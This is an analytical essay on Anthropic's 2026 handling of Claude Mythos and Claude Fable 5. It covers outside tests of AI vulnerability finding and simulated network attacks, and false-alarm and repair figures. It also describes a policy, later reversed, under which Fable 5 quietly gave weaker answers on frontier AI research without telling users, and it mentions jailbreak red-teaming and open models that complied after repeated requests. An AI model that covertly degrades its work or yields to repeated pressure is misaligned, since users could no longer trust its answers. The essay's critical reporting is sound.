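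Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* calls the company's actions understandable and argues that the way it justifies them makes it unusual. Those justifications give cynics something to criticize, but they also account for much of Anthropic's appeal. If this is right, the company's caution and its marketing may be impossible to separate, even for people who work there. Employees who joined because of the mission would want to withhold a dangerous model and would also be proud to see the company praised for it.

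### Objections that don't depend on the motive

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an article for The Globe and Mail, the computer security writer Schneier and the computer scientist Lie accept that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly. They call its decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but they object to how little the public knows and to who made the decision.

Anthropic had shown what Schneier and Lie call a highlight reel. It reported, for example, that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its previous best model. It also reported that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 sampled cases. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the model's reports described flaws that didn't exist. Schneier and Lie cite research on similar models that found that a model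 able to detect nearly every real bug also reports plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code.

Schneier and Lie also worried about software the partners don't make. Language models do best on material like their training data, which includes a lot of code from Linux and popular browsers but much less from medical devices, factories and regional banks. So Mythos may find fewer flaws in that software when a general programmer uses it. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing knowledge, while defenders in the same field might not have access to Mythos. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to give access to academics and specialists, such as engineers who work on industrial control systems.

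Readers of the essay raised sensible objections to this. One asked whether anyone needs a model like Mythos to attack industrial or medical software, since much of it is already known to be badly insecure. Another pointed out that wider access increases the risk of abuse, especially once professors share the model with their graduate students. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers, but did not call for a general release. Of their proposals, only funded access would give more people access to the model.

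Schneier and Lie's more fundamental objection is to who decides. By choosing its partners, Anthropic chose which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Its staff is limited and will overlook things, and if they overlook a flaw in a hospital's software, patients who had no say will suffer. They concluded that no for-profit company, "however well intentioned", should be allowed to make that choice in a democracy.

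Suppose leaked minutes of Anthropic's meetings proved that fear of misuse was its only reason for withholding Mythos. That would disprove Altman's accusation, but nobody would know the false-positive rate any better, and the small maker of heart monitors would still be waiting for access because the same few executives had decided it should. If the minutes instead proved that Anthropic wanted headlines, outside checks would be more urgent, but the checks themselves would hardly change.

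Marcus started from the opposite position and reached a similar conclusion. A friend who read his draft argued that governments need to oversee releases precisely because outsiders can't tell justified panic from advertising. Marcus also noted that the next company with such a model might show less restraint. On this view, people shouldn't have to judge a chief executive's character to know whether they are safe.

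Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun, raised the related concern that restricted access could concentrate power. Unlike LeCun, he takes the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, so his concern doesn't depend on doubting Anthropic's warning. A more dangerous and useful model gives more power to whoever decides who may use it. Most of the launch partners were already among the world's largest technology companies, and their products were among the first to benefit.

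Governments can use the same power. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* points to the US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, which showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at will. It warns that they may turn to Chinese AI, and argues that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run. Schneier and Lie don't go that far. Someone can think Mythos should have stayed restricted in April and still object that Anthropic alone drew up the list.

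Anthropic accepted part of this criticism in advance. It suggested in the announcement that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like this one. It did not propose letting that body overrule Anthropic on who gets a model or when.

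## Testing the claims made for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos because the model could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic also implied that attackers could not yet get the same abilities elsewhere. Outsiders have since tested all of these claims, mostly without access to Mythos.

The results depend heavily on how much of the search the testers do for the model. A model given one suspicious passage of code only has to explain what is wrong with it, while a model given a whole program also has to decide where to look and rule out many harmless passages. The kernel, or core, of the operating system FreeBSD has about 7.5 million lines of code in roughly 35,000 files, and the best-known flaw that Mythos found there is in a function of a few dozen lines.

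After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to build an attack that gets around the computer's protections, and many real flaws are of little use for that. Anthropic itself thought the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, the security company whose results prompted LeCun's remark about self-delusion, tested the easiest of these tasks. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company extracted the functions containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave them to eight small or cheap models, with some explanation of the surrounding program. Each model got one request and had no tools.

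All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, which had been in the code for 17 years and let an attacker take complete control of a machine over a network. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, although the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic behind it. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third classified the code as secure.

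A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated his check on more models, with three runs on each version, and added the results to its post on 9 April. Six models completed every run:

| Model | Flaw reported in the original code | Flaw reported in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
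| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The last three models in the table reported a flaw every time, whichever version of the code they saw, so their reports didn't indicate whether the code was safe. If someone ran all six models over 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, and the models raised false alarms at the average rate of two in three, each model would produce an average of about 667 reports, 666 of them wrong. In practice the rate would probably be lower, since repaired code closely resembles flawed code and most functions don't, but a person would still have many reports to check.

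AISLE also asked the models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible plans, but nobody built or ran the attacks. Mythos had used an inventive trick to fit its attack into the small space the flaw allowed. None of the small models' plans included this trick, though some offered other ways around the space limit.

Fort is open about most of these limits. He calls the results an upper bound on how well the models would do if they searched on their own, and writes that Mythos is almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". He claims that Anthropic overstated how exclusive its model's abilities were.

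The test supports that claim for one step, recognising a fairly simple flaw once someone has found the right function. It is poor evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of Mythos, repeated Anthropic's statement from a month earlier that Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic would probably not have published this if it were trying to hide how well existing models find flaws.

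AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It sells an automated system that finds and repairs flaws using whichever models suit the task, and it would lose business if customers came to believe that only Mythos could do this work. Fort, its founder and chief scientist, concluded that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". AISLE's commercial interest is a reason to check the test, and readers can do so because the company published the full transcripts. It also added the awkward results on repaired code to its post within two days of Anthropic's announcement.

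### Searching without directions

AISLE's next test addressed the most obvious objection, that AISLE had shown the models where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that feeds every file of a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews its findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

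AISLE first ran the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, using six models with three runs each. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none when run with the scanner. That is good evidence for AISLE's view that the surrounding system matters. But the count covers only false alarms about this flaw, and AISLE wrote the scanner after Anthropic had described the flaw in detail. The scanner's prompts are also tuned to a few common kinds of flaw, including this one.

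AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. After the scanner reviewed its own findings, hundreds remained. The company examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of other AI tools and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team began investigating another that appears to be 26 years old. AISLE spent under $100 on model fees for all the work in the post. It did not say how many of the hundreds of findings were real, which is the kind of figure Khlaaf had asked Anthropic for. Its published results also omit the scanner's performance on the harder OpenBSD flaw.

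In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two models small enough for a home computer. The first run missed the flaw he was looking for and produced 30 findings. He checked all 30 against the code, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to that flaw. When he repeated the scan on the right file, the same model caught the flaw in 17 of 17 tries, so the initial miss was bad luck. He then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, which cut the 30 findings to 5. Like AISLE, he has a commercial interest, since he sells a course on building such systems.

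*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, came closer to Anthropic's method but gave the models less help than AISLE's scanner did. Semgrep's researchers gave five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability in it. They ran each model eight times on each of the two flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. In those 80 runs, the models named the right function as their main finding three times and never explained the flaw completely. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after blaming other code.

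The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave a complete explanation once in eight runs, and Gemini failed each time.

Semgrep summed this up by writing that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That slightly overstates the result, because GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in two of the whole-file runs. The two companies disagree about whether pointing a model to a function counts as a revealing hint. AISLE thinks a good scanner can pick out the function automatically.

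Eight runs are also too few to show that a model would fail in a much larger search. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000, and this flaw was the most serious one it found. An older model that found the flaw in one run out of 100 would have a 92% chance of missing it in all eight of Semgrep's runs, but would find it about ten times in a thousand runs. Semgrep did not run the same test on Mythos, so nobody knows how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight runs.

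A third company, Vidoc Security, tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a standard procedure that divides the code into sections before reviewing it. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Opus 4.6 had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Dividing up the code probably explains much of the difference, which again supports the view that the system around the model matters a lot.

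These tests make it likely that a skilled team could already find some of the flaws Mythos found, using public models and a well-made system. This weakens the case for withholding Mythos, because attackers can build such systems too. The tests weaken that case less if the hard part for an attacker is exploiting a flaw, because none of these companies had a model do that.

### How people cited AISLE's result

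Many commentators credited AISLE's first test with more than it had shown. Schneier and Lie wrote in their April essay that the company had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller and cheaper models. AISLE had tested two of the anecdotes, and most of the models failed on the second. In Anthropic's anecdotes, Mythos also searched for the flaws itself, and in the FreeBSD case it also built a working attack.

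The Decoder said in its headline that the "myth" was crumbling as small models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs". The models did not hunt for anything, because AISLE gave them the code. The article was much more careful than the headline. It explained the false alarms on repaired code and noted that Mythos might still be better at building attacks.

LeCun's remark about self-delusion went beyond AISLE's evidence, which concerned what small models could do, not what Anthropic's staff believed. Fort called the Mythos announcement very good news for the field.

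AISLE's own summary contributed to this. It stated that eight out of eight models "detected Mythos's flagship FreeBSD exploit". An exploit is a working attack, whereas the models had detected the flaw. The summary also explained that the models saw only isolated code, but that is less memorable than eight out of eight. Anthropic's April announcement had the same weakness, because its count of flaws was ambiguous.

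By June, Schneier's view had hardened. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. None of the tests so far supports such a definite claim, because none compared Mythos with other models under the same conditions.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* includes Mythos itself, and supports Schneier for one narrow kind of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records. Mythos came 15th out of 17 set-ups in the share of known flaws it found. But Semgrep tested it through an Anthropic product that was also looking for many other kinds of flaw, and scored its answers differently from the others'. The low rank shows that Mythos is not the best tool for every job, which matters to customers. It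 is weak evidence about the danger Anthropic had described, which mostly concerned operating systems and browsers.

### The UK government's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and tested its ability to carry out an attack. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

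The simulation was easier than a real attack because the Institute gave Mythos access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment.

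In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 37% of such comparisons. The first completions of the second simulation make a real improvement more likely.

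These results are the best independent support for Anthropic's claim about attacks, because the Institute chose the tests and does not sell security software. They also make it more believable that Anthropic's staff were worried, since the staff had watched a model do things no earlier model could. But the results don't show that worry alone would have been enough to make Anthropic hold the model back, without publicity or a shortage of chips as further reasons.

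The Institute's tests give less support to the case for withholding Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the version of Mythos the Institute tested first. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with limits on high-risk uses, and a critic can fairly ask why Anthropic couldn't have done the same with Mythos. Anthropic said in April that its safeguards weren't ready, but outsiders had no way to check that.

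Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains part of the apparent tie in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. Several of the older tests were also too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models build attacks. On this index, the partners' version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although some of the scores came from the companies themselves, including Anthropic, the index is good evidence of a large advance in building attacks.

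Epoch AI could not reach a similar conclusion about finding flaws. It found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 well-known organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and OpenAI was paying for searches too. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

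### How long withholding can last

The copies of GPT-2 made in 2019 were a test of whether withholding a model could achieve anything. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. The strongest open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. In simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was then nearly seven months old. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

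If open models followed Mythos with the same lag, they would match it between August and November 2026. The Institute warned against this inference because its estimate of the lag rests on models from before the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made, so the gap could be longer this time. The Institute also gave less weight to the comparison on simulated attacks because it had only a few simulations.

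The Institute calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders. This time can make withholding a model worthwhile if defenders get the model first and use the months well. A delay might also matter more than it did with GPT-2, because nobody can recall the weights of a model as capable as Mythos once they are public, and the Institute found that the safeguards on current open models did little to stop it. One model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests.

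### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Nobody outside Anthropic could check most of what it claimed in April, and the company admitted that some of its claims were hard to verify. Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have been irresponsible. They did explain that they had asked the model to rank a program's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, set separate copies of it to work on the most promising files, and had another copy judge whether each report was "real and interesting". Human experts then checked the reports meant for maintainers.

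This process produced the 198 reports that experts reviewed. The experts agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were at most one level away in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated from this sample to more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of serious ones. But the sample may not represent the rest, because the model had already filtered the reports and Anthropic sent experts the most severe first. The company gave no overall rate of false alarms. It said it had found no false alarms in FFmpeg, where a testing tool can automatically confirm that a flaw is real, but many other kinds of flaw have no such test.

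The missing figure appeared on 22 May, at least for open-source software. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Experts, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those:

| Experts' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical as the model had said | 1,094 | 62.4% |
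| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

A false-alarm rate under 10% is low, and far better than clearbluejar's result with a small model, where one of 30 findings was a real defect. This largely resolves Khlaaf's objection, although Mythos had rated all the assessed findings as serious, and the false-alarm rate among its other reports may be higher.

In May, the experts agreed that only 69% of the real flaws were high or critical in severity. This is not quite the same measure as April's 89%, but the April sample had clearly given too favourable an impression of how accurate the model's severity ratings were.

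The update is evidence both for and against Anthropic's honesty. A company that only wanted to impress people would not have volunteered that more than a third of its serious findings were wrong or overrated. But Anthropic published the better number with the announcement, when public attention was greatest, and the worse one just over six weeks later. It may not have had the worse number in April, when its experts had reviewed only a small sample.

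### What partners and maintainers found

Organisations that used Mythos on their own software gave mostly favourable reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* summarises Anthropic's update. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

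Mozilla's result is the strongest of these, because its developers judged the flaws worth fixing and fixed them. It is evidence that Mythos finds flaws that matter, but it does not show that Mythos is ten times better than Opus 4.6, since Mozilla may have searched much harder with Mythos.

XBOW, a start-up that uses AI to test its customers' defences, called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less good at confirming that an attack would work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). XBOW also found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, which fits the experts' lower severity ratings in May. Companies testing several such models agreed that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers.

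Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was the least impressed maintainer. Mythos reported five flaws in curl. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Stenberg concluded that three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real flaw of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools, and called the announcement a very successful marketing stunt.

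His result is good evidence about curl, but it doesn't show that Mythos is weak. Other AI tools had already searched curl, and its developers had fixed what those tools found, so there may have been little left to find. The share of a model's reports that are false alarms also depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose a model finds every real flaw and raises 10 false alarms in any program of a certain size. Then 10% of its reports are wrong for a program with 90 real flaws, and two-thirds are wrong for a program with 5. The result also doesn't prove the marketing charge, because Anthropic could have sincerely overestimated how much Mythos would add to a program as well tested as curl.

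### Few repairs

The restricted release was meant to give defenders time to repair their software. They have made little progress on open-source projects. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Maintainers, many of them already flooded with poor AI-written reports, had asked the company to slow down.

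Outsiders also had trouble reconciling Anthropic's numbers. The company said that 88 of the repaired flaws had public security notices, but VulnCheck pointed out that nearly three weeks later its public list still showed only 27 repairs. The list was missing the FreeBSD flaw, the most famous one. Schneier, looking at the same update, wrote that something in the data seemed "fishy" and objected to having to trust the company. A slow or badly kept list would explain the discrepancy as well as dishonesty would, and Anthropic later added to the list.

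By November the gap between findings and fixes had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. It claimed that 94.2% of assessed findings were real. VulnCheck doubts this because the list also contained about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The claim could still be true, since these make up only 5.5% of the total and a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. But the duplicates do mean that Mythos found fewer new flaws than the total suggests.

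Maintainers have to do more of the checking themselves with a newer Anthropic scanner. Curl's developers decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received from it did not describe security flaws. The expert review in April was supposed to spare them that work.

Critics of Anthropic sometimes overstate results as much as the company's admirers do. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis as showing that the project had led to only 217 repairs. That can't be right for the whole project, because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The count evidently leaves out much of what partners repaired in their own products.

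The low number of repairs is evidence both for and against the value of withholding Mythos. Defenders of open-source software have repaired little in the time the restriction gave them, and more months may not help much unless somebody pays people to write and check the patches. But an attacker with a similar model could find any flaw that is still unpatched, so a general release would have been more dangerous than Anthropic assumed when it planned for quick repairs. The number is weak evidence on whether Mythos is dangerous or whether Anthropic was sincere, since an honest company can overestimate how fast volunteers will work.

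## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: an undisclosed limit on AI research

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a somewhat stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations, at first the members of Project Glasswing. Both have the same weights, but Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity classifiers for Glasswing's members.

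In its launch post, Anthropic listed the subjects that trigger a handover to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic described another restriction, on help with building advanced AI models, only in the system card, and users would not have known when it affected them.

### Whether the release came too soon

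In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models like Mythos to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In June, it said it had them. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks nearly everything the safeguards block, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

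Anthropic had never said how well the safeguards would have to work, so whether this met the April condition is a matter of opinion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts the April position that no existing safeguards were sufficient with a public release less than three months later. Urwin's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (2026) leaves open whether the strategy was "extreme caution or ingenious marketing".

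A short delay is to be expected if a restriction is temporary, provided that the dangerous ability stays restricted. By Anthropic's own tests, it did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers handed the work to that model. Anthropic had released the model without the skill it warned about. Its April explanation would be much less credible if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone with no limits on hacking.

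The marketing theory also predicts a quick release, since a company that has made a model famous will want to sell it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails", though she would presumably have said this whatever the reason was.

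The release also fits the theory that Anthropic had been short of chips and was waiting to make Mythos more efficient, as its leaked draft had suggested. In June the price fell by 60%, from $25 to $10 per million tokens read and from $125 to $50 per million written. A cut that large suggests that the model had become cheaper to run, although prices don't necessarily follow costs. Anthropic also admitted that capacity was limited, and it included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until this improved. The safeguards and the efficiency improvements may have been ready at about the same time, in which case the release date can't show which Anthropic had been waiting for.

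Anthropic got the safeguards ready quickly by making them crude. They sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, even harmless ones. This annoyed paying customers, which is some evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, though more than 95% of sessions involved no handover. Anthropic did not release Mythos behind equally crude filters in April, probably because it had not built and tested them yet, but only Anthropic knows how soon it could have had them ready.

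### The limit that users could not see

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic gave as examples the systems that prepare and run a model's main training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

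Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less well. Anthropic could make the answers worse by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it wrote, or retraining a small part of the model. According to the card, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | The same |
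| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | The same |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | The same |
| Building advanced language models | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer, without notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with notice |

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of traffic affected could be much larger within those organisations. If they made up 0.1% of customers and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, it would affect about 3%.

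Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit. First, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would stop people who ignored the terms. Second, it was worried about speeding up AI development. In the revised card, it quoted its February 2026 risk report, which warned of helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic had given much the same reason for delaying the first Claude in 2022, so it did not invent this worry to justify the Fable 5 limit.

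The rest of the card makes the danger look less urgent. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's concern, because a model can help a rival considerably without doing either. But the company also wrote that it was uncertain how severe the risk was, and Willison thought the justification still felt "pretty science-fiction".

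### How researchers responded

Researchers objected on social media within hours. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on technology policy, as writing that degrading research help without telling the user was "shockingly hostile". He also called the policy "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes his warning that it "raises the status of the argument that AI safety has been hype" to justify monopolistic behaviour.

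Ball was describing how the policy affected other people's suspicions, without saying that he shared them. His point is a serious one for Anthropic's defenders because critics had long claimed that labs used safety as a cover for hurting competitors, and this safety measure would hurt competitors in a way that customers could not see.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limit appalling and "anti-science". He objected that Anthropic had taken away his access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who had found OpenAI's choice over GPT-2 difficult in 2019, was much harsher about this limit. He wrote that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more unequal.

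Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Fable 5 would refuse to help with cancer research and become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The joke combines the open limit on biology with the hidden one on AI, which covered only the building of advanced language models. But nobody outside Anthropic could see which requests triggered the hidden limit, and a classifier can easily flag the wrong ones.

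Some of the critics had an interest in opposing the limit, since they wanted to use the model for the work that Anthropic was restricting. But Goldman reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, so rivals' resentment can't explain the whole reaction. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, was among those who praised the model. His only criticism was that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

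### Why the secrecy mattered

Researchers who know about a limit can use another model or do the work by hand, but if the limit is hidden they have no reason to, and the model's weaker answers may end up in their results. Someone might ask Fable 5 to program a new training method, find that the method works worse than the old one, and abandon a good idea because the model had written poor code.

The undisclosed limit also gives researchers reason to distrust answers it didn't affect. Suppose it affects 5% of a researcher's requests, half of the affected answers are bad, and 10% of the other answers are bad. Out of 1,000 requests, the limit produces 25 bad answers and ordinary mistakes produce 95. About one in five of these 120 bad answers comes from the limit, but the researcher can't tell which ones, and so has reason to distrust them all.

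In the original passage, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected Fable 5 to keep giving helpful answers under the limit. The passage did not say that the model would insert errors, which is what "sabotage" suggests. But outsiders can't tell a deliberately mediocre answer from an honest mistake.

One technical argument for secrecy is that people trying to get around a safeguard learn from each refusal, while a hidden limit doesn't show them whether they have succeeded. This argument applies at least as well to hacking and biological weapons, where the possible harm is easier to see, but Anthropic used open limits for both and hid the restriction that most directly affected its competitors.

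That doesn't prove the motive was commercial. Labs that fear a race and labs that simply want to win both want to slow other developers down. The limit also cost Anthropic almost no sales, so it was a much weaker costly signal than withholding Mythos Preview, even if chips were scarce in April.

Anthropic said it was worried about developers without good safeguards, so exempting developers who had them would have been better evidence of a safety motive. Its launch post offered vetted users fuller access for cybersecurity and biology, but not for AI development. Anthropic could also have answered Howard's criticism by restricting its own use of Mythos 5 for AI research. It might reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other people's, which is a coherent position, but competitors would have to accept Anthropic as the judge of whose safeguards are good enough.

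Anthropic disclosed the policy, which counts in its favour. A company set on deceiving its customers could have left the passage out, and outsiders might never have worked out why the answers were weaker. Goldman calls the passage buried, but it was in the card's introduction. The launch post is harder to defend because it listed restricted subjects and promised a notice whenever a handover occurred, so a customer who read it would reasonably have thought the list was complete.

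### The apology and what remained restricted

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Requests about building advanced language models would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking did. Through the API, Fable 5 would refuse such requests and give a reason, unless the developer had set up another model to take over. Anthropic changed the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front.

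The company warned that the open version might wrongly flag more harmless requests for a while. But users can see and report these mistakes, which makes this version easier to correct.

Anthropic no longer hid the limit, but Fable 5 still would not help others build advanced models. *Behold Mythos!* objected to that too, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to create competing applications. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's claim that faster AI development is itself dangerous. The paper still considered it reasonable to reserve the full model for selected users while security teams prepared. It reported the marketing theory as the view of some observers without adopting it.

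Disclosed limits also make Anthropic's claims harder to check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from The Batch, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. It did so every time on ProgramBench, a programming test. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

The quick reversal shows that Anthropic cares what researchers think of it, but not that it is sincere, since a cynical lab would care too. It is better evidence that outside criticism works when a lab publishes enough for people to criticise. Unfortunately, it also gives other labs a reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic was criticised for a policy it had disclosed and might have avoided that by saying nothing.

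### The US government's block

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, soon after the argument over the hidden limit ended, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

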